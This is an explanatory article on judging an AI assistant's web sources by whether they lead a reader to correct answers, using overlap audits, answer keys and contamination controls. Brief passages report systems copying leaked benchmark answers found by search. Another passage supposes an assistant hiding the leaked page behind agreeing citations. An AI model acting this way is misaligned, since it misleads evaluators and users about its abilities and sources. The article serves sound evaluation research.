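# Testing an AI assistant's choice of sources by whether it leads to correct answers

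## What it means to test a choice of sources by the answers it yields

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer many questions by searching the web and citing the pages they use. Some search engines now do this too. Google, for example, shows AI Overviews, which are short answers written by its Gemini model, with links, above the ordinary results. These systems often cite different pages from the ones an ordinary search would rank first. The difference may reflect good selection, as when an assistant skips an advertisement and finds the relevant study. It may also reflect bias, such as a tendency to favour certain publishers or pages that agree with what the assistant would have written anyway. It is hard to tell which from the answer and its links alone.

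One way to test an assistant's choice of sources is to have the same person or model answer a set of questions twice, once using the assistant's sources and once using those from an ordinary search engine. The questions need answers that are established well enough to mark responses right or wrong. Comparing the two scores shows which sources led to more correct answers.

### From a question to a list of citations

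In the simplest arrangement, the assistant passes the user's words to a search tool and answers from the top results. In its developer documentation, OpenAI distinguishes this from "agentic" search, in which the model runs a search, looks at the results and decides whether to search again. It can also open a page or look for a phrase inside one. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before sending it to outside search providers, according to OpenAI's help pages. Google describes a similar step called "query fan-out". If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

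Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. A search engine ranks pages for roughly those words. An assistant might instead search for randomized trials of antibiotics in colds, and separately for how long a cold usually lasts, then read a dozen pages and cite five. A page from the search engine's top results may be missing from those five because the assistant's rewritten queries never found it, or because the model read it and either rejected it or used it without citing it. OpenAI notes that the list of pages a model consulted is often longer than the list it cites. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that its models find further supporting pages while generating a response, so a cited page is not necessarily one that the answer started from.

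A baseline is an independent way of finding sources for the same question, used for comparison with the assistant's choices. It is most often the first five or ten results of a search engine. A source set is all the pages a reader receives for one question, and a departure is any page that the assistant adds to or leaves out of the baseline's source set. Omissions deserve as much attention as additions and are harder to notice. For example, an assistant could cite five respectable pages about colds but leave out the page that summarizes the trials, and a reader couldn't tell from the links that it was missing.

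### How far assistants depart from ordinary search

The usual measure of departure is Jaccard overlap, the number of pages that two sets share divided by the number of distinct pages in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the search engine and the assistant each supply five pages on antibiotics and colds, and two pages appear in both sets. There are 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 distinct pages, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/8, or 25%. Jaccard figures look lower than you might expect, since each set here shares 40% of its pages with the other.

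Overlap scores also fall when one list is longer than the other. If an assistant cites twenty pages, including all five baseline pages, the overlap is again 25%. For this reason *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a study of how much AI search engines' citations overlap, also reports containment, the number of shared pages divided by the size of the smaller set. Containment is 40% in the earlier example and 100% in this one.

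Several audits in 2026 measured these differences on a large scale. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, assembled 11,500 queries, including real search queries, debate questions and shopping requests, and compared the pages on Google's ordinary first page of results with those behind its AI Overviews. On the 7,439 queries for which every system in the study returned sources, page-level overlap averaged 18%, or a little under three shared pages per query. Both lists held about nine pages, so unequal length does not explain the figure. Overlap was higher on debate questions (24%) and lowest on retail keywords (8%).

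Some of that departure is variation between runs of the same system. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same moment, the two sets of AI Overview sources overlapped by 66% and the two sets of ordinary results by 78%. Sources vary more over longer intervals. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked AI search citations for about six weeks and found average overlaps of 34% to 42% from one day to the next. An audit that collects each system's sources once, on different days, will therefore overstate how much the systems' sources differ. Grossman and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting both lists at the same time, and the 18% overlap they found is far below the overlap between two runs of either system.

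Chatbots' sources appear to differ from Google's even more. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with four AI systems that had web access, using 1,000 queries made by filling 100 "rank the best..." templates with ten consumer topics each, such as smartphones and airlines. The study compared the domains of Google's top ten results with those of all the links each AI system cited, so two different pages from one site counted as a match. Average overlap with Google was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. GPT-4o shared no domain with Google on more than half the queries.

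These numbers are low even though matching by domain is normally more lenient than matching by page. But Grossman and colleagues also found the least agreement on shopping questions, so the low numbers may reflect the topic as much as the chatbots. The models are also no longer current. A question such as "what is the best smartphone?" has no correct answer, so this design could not have shown whose sources were better.

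How far an AI assistant's sources seem to depart from a search engine's ranking depends heavily on how many of the search results one counts. Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Overviews present information "backed up by top web results". In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked this against 7,583 overviews gathered from trending searches over 40 days. On average, 31.5% of the domains an overview cited were among the top five results, 48.0% were among the top ten, and 70.2% were somewhere on the first page, which held about 32 links.

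### Why overlap and credibility ratings cannot separate selection from bias

Overlap measures how much two sets of sources differ, but not which set is better. In the antibiotics example, the assistant replaced three of the search engine's five pages. The overlap is 25% whether the three new pages are summaries of clinical trials or come from clinics that sell antibiotics online. Replacing the pages might also make no difference to the answer. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two companies' AI-written answers in Chinese, with Google's English answers as a reference. The answers were fairly close in meaning, but the sets of sites behind them, pooled across all queries, overlapped by at most 3.4%. Two systems can evidently reach similar answers from very different sources, though both answers may be wrong.

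The baseline shouldn't be treated as the correct list, because search rankings also have faults. Site owners pay specialists to raise their positions, and in the searches that Xu and colleagues collected, half of all first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. Search engines also disagree with one another, so how far a list appears to depart from the baseline depends on which engine supplies the baseline. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Grossman and colleagues found less agreement between the ordinary results of Google and Bing (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews (0.23).

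Xu and colleagues rated the sources themselves, using a published index that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites into one score between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The domains that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the full first page of ordinary results, and they averaged higher in all 19 topic categories. However, the ordinary results scored slightly higher when only the first result, or the first three, were counted. Since people mostly read from the top, that narrower comparison is arguably fairer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a later health audit, found that AI Overviews cited somewhat less credible pages than the top five ordinary results.

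Even a stable verdict would leave the main question open, because these ratings describe whole sites, and the reader needs a page that helps with a particular question. A highly rated newspaper may publish a columnist's claim that antibiotics cured his cold, and a video platform with a poor score may host a lecture by an infectious-disease specialist. Many sites also have no score. The index covered 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page. It didn't cover nfl.com, which is presumably a good source for American football results.

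### The test

The alternative is to judge sources by whether a reader can answer questions correctly from them. The test uses questions with settled answers, which form the answer key. For each question, the assistant and a baseline each supply a set of sources. The same reader, a person or a language model, answers the question from each set, with neither attempt informing the other, and both answers are marked against the key. The accuracy gain is the reader's accuracy with the assistant's sources minus its accuracy with the baseline's. If the baseline is a search engine, and the reader gets 81 of 100 questions right from the assistant's sources and 74 from the search engine's, the gain is 7 percentage points. Because the questions, reader and key are the same in both cases, any difference beyond chance should come from the sources.

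The answer key for the antibiotics question rests on *Antibiotics for the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis* (Kenealy and Arroll, 2025), a systematic review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials. The review found no evidence that antibiotics help with a common cold in children or adults, but did find evidence of significant side effects in adults. *Herbal Medicine in Acute and Chronic Sinusitis; Still a Cinderella?*, a review of sinusitis treatments, gives the figures behind this conclusion. Across 1,047 trial participants, the risk ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.51), where 1 would mean that antibiotics and placebo did equally well. The interval is wide, so a sensible key would accept "there is no good evidence that they do" as well as "no". A reader who concluded from the search engine's five pages that antibiotics save a day or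 two would be marked wrong. If the same reader answered "no" from the assistant's five, the assistant would gain a point on this question for its departures from the search engine's choices.

Results on a few hundred questions can show a pattern that a single question can't. A positive gain may mean that the assistant departs from ordinary search because it selects sources well. It may also come from answer-first selection, in which the assistant already has an answer and picks pages that agree with it. When that answer is correct, the pages will tend to be correct too, and the reader's score rises. This possibility is one reason to doubt that a gain would hold on contested questions, where informed people disagree and there is no accepted answer to mark against.

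If the gain is close to zero, the departures made little net difference to correctness, even if the two source sets had few pages in common. Both sets may have contained the answer, as can easily happen with a well-documented topic like the common cold. Or the reader may not have needed sources, which can be checked by measuring its closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly with no pages. Helpful and harmful departures can also cancel out in the average.

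A negative gain means the reader did worse with the assistant's pages than with the ordinary results. Bias could cause this, but so could poor searching, such as rewritten queries that drift from what the user asked. The cause can't be determined from the score alone. It may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant's links for questions of that kind, since the ordinary results were more useful either way.

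## Choosing questions whose answers are settled

A badly chosen set of questions can make the accuracy gain meaningless. Even a question with a well-established answer can be useless for judging an assistant's sources, for instance if the reader already knew the answer or the assistant and the baseline supplied the same pages.

### Requirements for a usable question

Someone must have established the answer independently of both source sets. Otherwise the marking only shows whether the sources agree with themselves. The answer should also have stopped changing. In early 2020 some reports suggested that ibuprofen might worsen COVID-19, and an answer key written that spring might have marked this wrong answer correct. Search systems in the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a series of experiments on health search that ran from 2019 to 2022, were later asked to avoid or flag articles that repeated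 the claim. Some questions have no settled answer, so they can't be used in this test. The answer file for TREC's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track*, for example, has a separate code for treatments on which the evidence is inconclusive.

The answer also can't be so well known that sources make no difference. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 97% without web search and 99% with it on 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. When the score without sources is already 97%, better sources can add at most three percentage points.

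Well-known questions still have some value, because poor sources can lead a reader away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. Without tools, the models answered an average of 26.1% correctly, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. When the models could search a collection with every page supporting the right answer removed, the average fell to 6.2%. A question the reader can already answer can therefore expose harmful sources, but it can't show that sources helped. Closed-book accuracy is worth measuring for each question before the main test.

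The two source sets must differ. If they are identical, any difference between the reader's two answers is chance, and including the question dilutes the result. If 50 of 100 questions have identical sources and contribute nothing, a gain of 14 points on the other 50 becomes a gain of 7 points overall. Identical sets are probably rare, because AI Overviews overlap little with Google's ordinary results. A more common problem is that the pages differ but all give the same answer. The choice of sources matters less when none of the available pages are misleading. The TREC organizers dropped three of the 35 questions assessed in 2021, and eight of the 45 assessed in 2022, because the assessors had found no pages arguing for the wrong answer.

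Whether a question passes this check should depend only on the pages. Keeping only the questions on which the reader's answer changed would exaggerate any effect the sources had.

Finally, the topics should resemble those on which people will trust the assistant. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews differed from ordinary results more on some topics than on others, so there is little reason to assume that a gain on health questions would hold for shopping or law. This requirement conflicts with the need for answers unfamiliar to the model, because people mostly ask about common things, and models can already answer many questions about those.

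### Circular answer keys

An answer key is circular when it comes from the same documents that one of the source sets favours. For example, an assistant might add the word "Cochrane" to every search and cite whatever comes up. On 100 questions with answers taken from Cochrane reviews, it would easily beat an ordinary search engine without exercising any judgement. Its score would not measure how it performs where Cochrane has no review or an outdated one. Even if every answer in the key is correct, testers can't use a key from a single publisher to distinguish a good judge of sources from a system that simply prefers that publisher.

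An assistant can have a large advantage when its sources include the documents the questions were written from. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. A system built on GPT-4o, with a searchable store of those guidelines, answered 87% correctly. A system that had to find them on the open web answered 67% correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 60%. The two search systems used different language models, so the 20-point gap can't be attributed to the sources alone.

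Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the comparison "slightly biased". That wording seems too mild for a comparison of source choices, although they were testing whether models could give answers that follow the guidelines. They also suggest restricting web search to authoritative sites such as the academy's own, but a gain from that restriction on these 130 questions would be circular too.

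Circularity is harder to spot when the answer key draws on a large database. Wang and colleagues also tested Valyu Deep Research, a commercial system that appears to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. On MedQA, it never opened a page containing both the question and its answer. It did so for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, which are written from PubMed abstracts. Any system that searched only PubMed would have an advantage on PubMedQA, even if it was poor at judging sources on the rest of the web.

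There are three partial remedies. One is to accept an answer only when two organizations have reviewed the evidence separately. Their references are worth checking, since a national guideline may rest on the same Cochrane review it seems to confirm. Another is to draw the answer key from many publishers and report the gain for each publisher. A third is to remove the page that supplied the key's answer from both source sets and have the reader answer again. If the gain disappears, it came from finding that page. Finding it could still be good selection, because the page that settles a question is often the best one to cite, so both scores are worth reporting.

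### Where to get questions, and what they cost

The easiest option is to reuse yes-or-no health questions. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search systems on shared tasks. It started the TREC Health Misinformation Track partly because incorrect search results can lead people to make bad decisions. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes 50 questions about whether a treatment works, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" Half the treatments help, so always answering "no" gets only half the questions right.

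For each question, the organizers took the answer from a source they considered credible and recorded the link. Assessors then judged pages from a collection of over a billion, captured in April 2019. They rated how useful and credible each page was and whether it supported the treatment, and were told not to consult the official answer.

Sources matter on these questions. In 2021, the results of a standard keyword search resembled an ideal list of harmful pages slightly more than an ideal list of helpful ones (0.144 against 0.122, where a higher score means a closer match).

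The weak point is that each answer relies on one source, which isn't always a systematic review. The answer about ice on burns, for example, comes from a hospital's news page. Anyone reusing the questions should check each answer against a systematic review, and drop any question that has no review or whose evidence has changed.

The questions may also have become too easy. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues) lists entries based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, that answered 86% of the track's 50 questions correctly. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 100 questions from the 2021 and 2022 tracks without giving it any sources. Anyone using the set today should run the same closed-book check on their own reader.

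Questions written from professional guidelines are closer to what specialists ask, but they take more work. Masanneck and colleagues, all practising neurologists, chose five clinically relevant points from each guideline and wrote two questions on each, one about a hypothetical patient and one about general knowledge. They asked nine systems every question four times, producing 4,680 free-text answers. Two doctors rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly without documents, which suggests that sources could still improve accuracy considerably on these questions, at least for models of that generation.

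Hard fact-finding questions are much easier to mark, because the answer is usually a name, a date or a number. The effort goes into confirming that the web supports it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned BrowseComp into a test with a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages, so that every system searches the same material. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence, and 830 of the 1,266 questions remained.

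OpenAI's o3 model, given the answers, first searched for supporting pages, and the annotators looked for more where its evidence was insufficient. But 124 questions were dropped before any person saw them because o3 supplied no usable evidence. The remaining questions may favor systems that search the way o3 does, which is a milder form of circularity.

The bigger drawback is that these questions are so unlike ordinary ones. For one in *LiveBrowseComp*, a searcher must identify a piece of software from clues involving a solar eclipse, a World Health Organization report and a Canadian company with a bird in its name. A searcher who finds the right page seldom has conflicting evidence to weigh. Someone choosing an assistant for health advice would probably learn more from new yes-or-no questions on the TREC model, with answers confirmed by more than one review. Forecasts and disputes that have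 since been resolved are closer to contested questions, but they raise their own problems about which sources existed at the time.

### When a search finds the answer key

Researchers often publish their test questions and answers online so that others can use them. An assistant with live search may then find the answer key. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when a retrieved page contains clues to an answer because it derives from the test. For example, if a question asks whether antibiotics help with colds, a Cochrane review stating that they don't is a legitimate source, but a copy of a medical quiz with the same question and "no" marked as correct is a leak.

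Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search systems on three public question sets and checked whether the retrieved links led to copies of those sets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They found copies for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In some logs, a system dropped its own calculation and used the leaked answer instead.

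When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this amounts to at most about half a point on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. These leakage rates are minimums, because the check covered only one site and counted only links containing the name of the question set.

Wang and colleagues also looked at forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six sets of mostly medical questions. The agent found explicit answers for about 1% of questions in MedXpertQA, 3% in MedQA and 24% in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time immediately before it found a leaked answer and 79% immediately after. This somewhat overstates the effect, because steps with no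 working answer counted as wrong.

The effect on overall scores was smaller. Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at about 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to come from comparing accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) with accuracy on the 77 where searches turned up no benchmark-related links (20.8%). The estimate is rough because those 77 may have been harder. Even widespread leakage can make almost no difference. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of its 100 MedQA questions, but it could already answer nearly all the questions without them.

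A leak in both source sets raises both scores and tends to hide any real difference between the sets. If the leak is only in the assistant's set, it raises the accuracy gain. This could well happen, because assistants often run several searches and open more pages than a search engine's first page lists. If the reader would otherwise have got half of the leaked questions wrong, a 3% leak would add 1.5 points to the gain, and a 24% leak would add 12.

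### Keeping leaked answers out

Blocking domains is the simplest countermeasure, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that it helps, but a list of blocked sites is never complete. Wang and colleagues describe a leaked answer on the homework site Chegg, for example. Publishers of test questions sometimes restrict access or add a "canary string", unusual text that helps developers exclude the questions from training data. Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other people had uploaded, some with the canary string removed.

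Writing new questions avoids existing copies and can also make the reader less likely to know the answers already. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. It excludes widely reported events, as well as figures that might still change, such as box-office totals. It also includes only questions that three people could not answer after searching for 30 minutes. Without tools, models answered fewer than 2% of these questions, compared with up to 44.5% on BrowseComp.

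However, lower scores on recent questions don't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written, even when they come from the same material. *LiveBrowseComp* partly addresses this concern with a human comparison, in which people solved 31% of its questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

New questions stop being new once they are published, and even using them in a test can leave traces. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses Anthropic's observation that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. An assistant that searches such a site during a test may leave its guesses where another assistant can find them.

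Date limits restrict a search to pages from before the questions were published, but they often let later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on forecasting questions, where any page written after the cut-off could give away the outcome. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one retrieved page contained major information from after the cut-off. The answer itself appeared for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A date limit can also exclude a new review that the assistant would have been right to cite.

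Even with these measures, testers still need to check what happened in each run. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that leakage through search depends on the system, its access to the web and what it retrieved that day, so question writers can't guarantee that a later test will be free of leakage. They recommend reviewing the record of searches and opened pages, and they don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard.

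The record should include every page the assistant opened, even those it didn't cite. An assistant could find a leaked answer on one page, leave that page out of its citations, and cite five respectable pages that agree with the answer. A reviewer couldn't detect this answer-first selection from the cited pages alone.

### A screening procedure

The following checks put the cheaper steps first:

1. Ask whether a user might plausibly put the question to the assistant.
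2. Find the answer in a systematic review or similar assessment, and look for a second one that did its own work. Reject the question if the evidence is inconclusive or the answer has recently changed.
3. Put the question to the reader several times with no sources. If it is always right, keep the question only as a check for harmful sources.
4. Collect both source sets and confirm that they differ. Note whether either contains the page behind the answer key.
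5. Search the opened pages for the question's wording, and read any close match to see whether it comes from a copy of the test.

People certainly ask whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. The answer rests on the Cochrane review by Kenealy and Arroll, and a second assessment should still confirm it. Most current models probably know the answer, so if the reader is a model, the question may only detect harm from the sources, while a human reader might well learn something from them. The two sets of sources in the earlier example shared two pages out of eight, so they differ enough. If the Cochrane review is among the assistant's sources but not the search engine's, the reader should answer again with that page removed. The question can stay in the test under these conditions.

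The question "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", from the 2022 TREC set, should be left out. The official answer is no, which is surely right, but its source is a page on WD-40's own British website. A search for WD-40 and arthritis would probably find that page, so it could easily appear in either source set, and the reader would then be marked correct for repeating the page that the official answer came from. It would be hard to find an independent review to replace it, since few researchers are likely to have tested WD-40 as a treatment for arthritis.

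## Building the source sets and choosing who reads them

Calculating the accuracy gain takes only two runs per question, one with the baseline's pages and one with the assistant's. But a gain of 7 points could have several explanations, and a few extra runs can rule some of them out. The size of the gain also depends on how testers prepare the pages and who reads them.

### Six conditions for each question

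In the antibiotics example, the search engine and the assistant each supply five pages, and two pages appear in both sets. The same reader would answer the question under six conditions:

| Condition | Pages the reader gets | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | None | What the reader already knows |
| Baseline sources | The search engine's five | What an ordinary search adds to that |
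| Assistant's sources | The assistant's five | The accuracy gain, once the baseline score is subtracted |
| Shared pages | The two in both sets | How far the reader gets without any departures |
| Union | All eight | Whether the two sets together beat either one alone |
| Random replacement | The two shared pages and three random lower-ranked results | Whether the assistant's particular choices matter, or any change would do |

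The run without sources measures the reader's closed-book accuracy, and the other scores are hard to interpret without it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 60% with sources. If the first scores 10% without sources and the second 50%, the sources added 50 points to the first system's score and only 10 to the second's.

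Xia also gives the model only the passages known to support the answer. In this test, that would be the page behind the answer key. This optional seventh run shows what the reader can do with good evidence, and it lets testers work out how much of the possible improvement a source set delivers:

share = (accuracy with the source set − accuracy with no sources) / (accuracy with the key's page − accuracy with no sources)

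Suppose the reader scores 50% with no sources and 90% with the key's page, a gain of 40 points. A baseline score of 74% is then 24/40, or 60%, of that gain, and an assistant's score of 81% is 31/40, or 78%. The ratio is meaningless if the reader scores no higher with the key's page than with no sources. It can also exceed 100%, because other pages may supply context that the key's page lacks.

A later section uses the shared-pages and union runs to diagnose the gain by splitting it into the effects of additions and omissions. These runs aren't fair comparisons, because a set of two pages and a set of eight differ in length as well as content. A reader who does worse with all eight pages than with five may have met contradictory claims or may have had too much to read.

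The random-replacement run avoids that problem. It uses five pages, like the baseline and the assistant's set, and two of them appear in all three sets. Testers could draw the other three at random from results 11 to 50 of the same search. If the assistant's set and the random set both beat the baseline by 7 points, the search engine's top results were probably poor and almost any replacements would have helped, so the assistant's gain would not be evidence of good selection. One draw might include an excellent page by luck, so averaging over several is worthwhile.

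The replacements should come from the same search because pages on unrelated topics are too easy to ignore. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that adding one strongly distracting passage to a passage with the answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Unrelated pages can even appear to help. Cuconasu and colleagues found that random documents raised accuracy by up to about 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated those experiments in *The Powerless Noise* (2026) and saw the benefit again under the original settings, which cut answers off after 15 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The benefit weakened or disappeared when newer models got clearer instructions and room for a full answer.

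### What to hold equal

The number and length of the pages affect accuracy even when every page is relevant. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the facts a model needed and the question. When they stretched 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts exactly for 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. On the same kind of problem, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by one point and Claude 3.5's by about 68. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but five full web pages can easily reach this length.

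If the assistant cites twelve pages, testers can extend the baseline from the search engine's first five results to its first twelve. The alternative is to discard seven citations, but it is rarely clear which ones the assistant would have dropped. The pages also need a common length limit. Keeping only the opening of each page is simple but loses evidence. In BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection described earlier, the first 512 tokens of the relevant pages include the answer for 86.5% of questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on that collection rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when Chen and colleagues let it open whole pages. A better method is to extract from each page the passages most relevant to the question, using the same program and word limit for both sets.

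An assistant that finds short, clear pages helps its users, and matching the pages by trimming them to the same length hides this. I would therefore treat the matched comparison as the main result and also run the test with untrimmed pages, as a user would find them.

Position matters too, so the two shared pages should occupy the same places in every set, and testers should shuffle the rest and repeat the run in several orders. Shuffling discards the search engine's ranking, which is acceptable because the test is about which pages each system chose. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) compared ways of presenting evidence to the same model and found that presentation affects how the model uses it. One program should therefore give every page the same layout, converting it to plain text under the same headings. The publisher's name and the date can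 stay, because a real user would take them into account.

Converting a web page to text sometimes loses the fact needed to answer the question. *FineVerify* (2026) describes an OECD page on mammography machines that shows the relevant 2023 data only after the visitor clicks, which doesn't change the web address. Testers should check both sets for failed captures, because a set with more interactive pages would otherwise score lower even if its sources were just as good.

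Both sets should also be collected at the same time. *EverydayBench* (2026), which checks an AI agent's claims against the live pages it cites, notes that a correct claim may no longer match its source after a price or review count changes. *VistaHop* (2026) recommends recording the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. *SciHazard* (2026) stores every search response under a code derived from the query, settings and date filter, so that a repeat run gets identical results. Those responses contain only links and short extracts, so a source test must also save the page text.

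Finally, the reader must not see the assistant's own summary or the captions it wrote for its links. If "No, antibiotics don't help with colds" appears above the five links, the reader can copy it without opening a page, and the test measures the assistant's answer instead of its sources. A Google results page used as the baseline may include an AI Overview, which must also be removed.

### Live search or a frozen collection

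Live search shows what users get, but nobody can repeat the experiment exactly because pages and rankings change. A frozen collection such as BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, avoids this problem. On average, each question has 6.1 pages of supporting evidence, including 2.9 that contain the answer, and about 76 pages that look relevant but don't help. Chen and colleagues found the unhelpful pages by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and saving what Google returned.

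They then gave the same models different search tools. BM25, a long-established keyword method, scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for page length. An embedding retriever converts the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions correctly with no search, 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding retriever called Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

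GPT-5 did both the searching and the reading, so the 14-point difference doesn't quite isolate the effect of better sources. The model wrote its own queries and decided when to stop, averaging 23.2 searches with BM25 and 21.7 with the embedding retriever. To test the sources themselves, researchers would save the pages from each run and give them to a separate reader.

Another concern is that the collection began with pages that o3 found after seeing the answers, so it is sure to contain supporting pages despite being fairly small. A user searching the web can't count on that. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a live Google search tool instead, it scored 59.9%, ten points lower than with the embedding retriever. This is consistent with the concern but doesn't confirm it, because the search methods also differed. *FineVerify* also identified 10 errors in the answer key for a subset of 200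 questions.

### How a weak baseline can create a gain

Later work suggests that much of the embedding retriever's advantage came from a poorly configured BM25. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found that BM25's original settings didn't adjust properly for page length, and that it became highly competitive with settings suited to long documents. *SAGE* (2026) also points out that the embedding retriever indexed only the first 4,096 tokens of each page, while BM25 indexed everything. This helps the embedding retriever when answers appear early, because its index excludes the distracting text further down.

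Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, built a search agent around a better-configured version of BM25, the keyword method. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini answered 74.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. When they regraded the original runs with their own automated judge, GPT-5 scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the embedding retriever. BM25 had therefore gone from 15 points behind the embedding retriever to slightly ahead of it. With the newer GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini reached 83.1%.

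Pi-Serini changed more than the BM25 settings. Its model could also browse up to 1,000 results per search and open whole pages, whereas the original agents saw only the beginnings of five results. But in a separate comparison on 100 questions, using GPT-5.4, adjusting two BM25 settings alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues tuned those settings on questions from the same benchmark, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

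The size of the collection also affects the gap. Chen and colleagues added millions of other web pages, for a total of nearly 9.8 million, and found that the search methods kept the same ranking. But for one model, Qwen3-32B, the embedding retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. All of this model's scores were low, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled for training language models, rather than building a collection around the questions. It kept only questions whose answers those documents supported. Eighty BrowseComp-Plus questions qualified, more than half of them after some revision. With BM25 keyword search, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of these correctly, compared with 52.5% without searching. Each figure comes from a single run, but keyword search can evidently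 work well in a very large collection not designed for the test.

An assistant could gain 15 points over a badly configured baseline and nothing over a good one. Testers using a frozen collection should tune the baseline on questions outside the test and report results against at least two search methods. Testers can't tune a commercial search engine, but a second engine is a useful check.

Outside testers normally can't make consumer assistants such as ChatGPT search a frozen collection, because these products use their own search providers. For them, the practical compromise is to collect both source sets from the live web at the same time, save the pages, and show readers only the saved copies. Testers can then repeat the reading step with the same pages, even though they can't reproduce the original search.

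Some questions require the web as it stood on an earlier date. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested a service that returns only content saved before a cut-off. A model forecasting 150 events from these pages did about as well as the betting market had at that date. With an ordinary publication-date filter, the model beat the market, presumably because the filter let later information through. The service didn't reproduce the old search rankings, though, and slightly favoured pages that became prominent afterwards.

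### Choosing the readers

A strong model used as the reader may already know the answers. On another part of the *CMASS* set, adapted from the HotpotQA collection, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7% without searching and 94.6% with it, which leaves little room for one source set to outperform another. A strong model may also overlook evidence in the pages it receives. *LiveBrowseComp* examined what four search agents did after finding a page that supported the right answer. The evidence appeared in their reasoning or final answer within the next three steps less than a third of the time. A reader with only five pages to consider would probably do better, but giving a model a page doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

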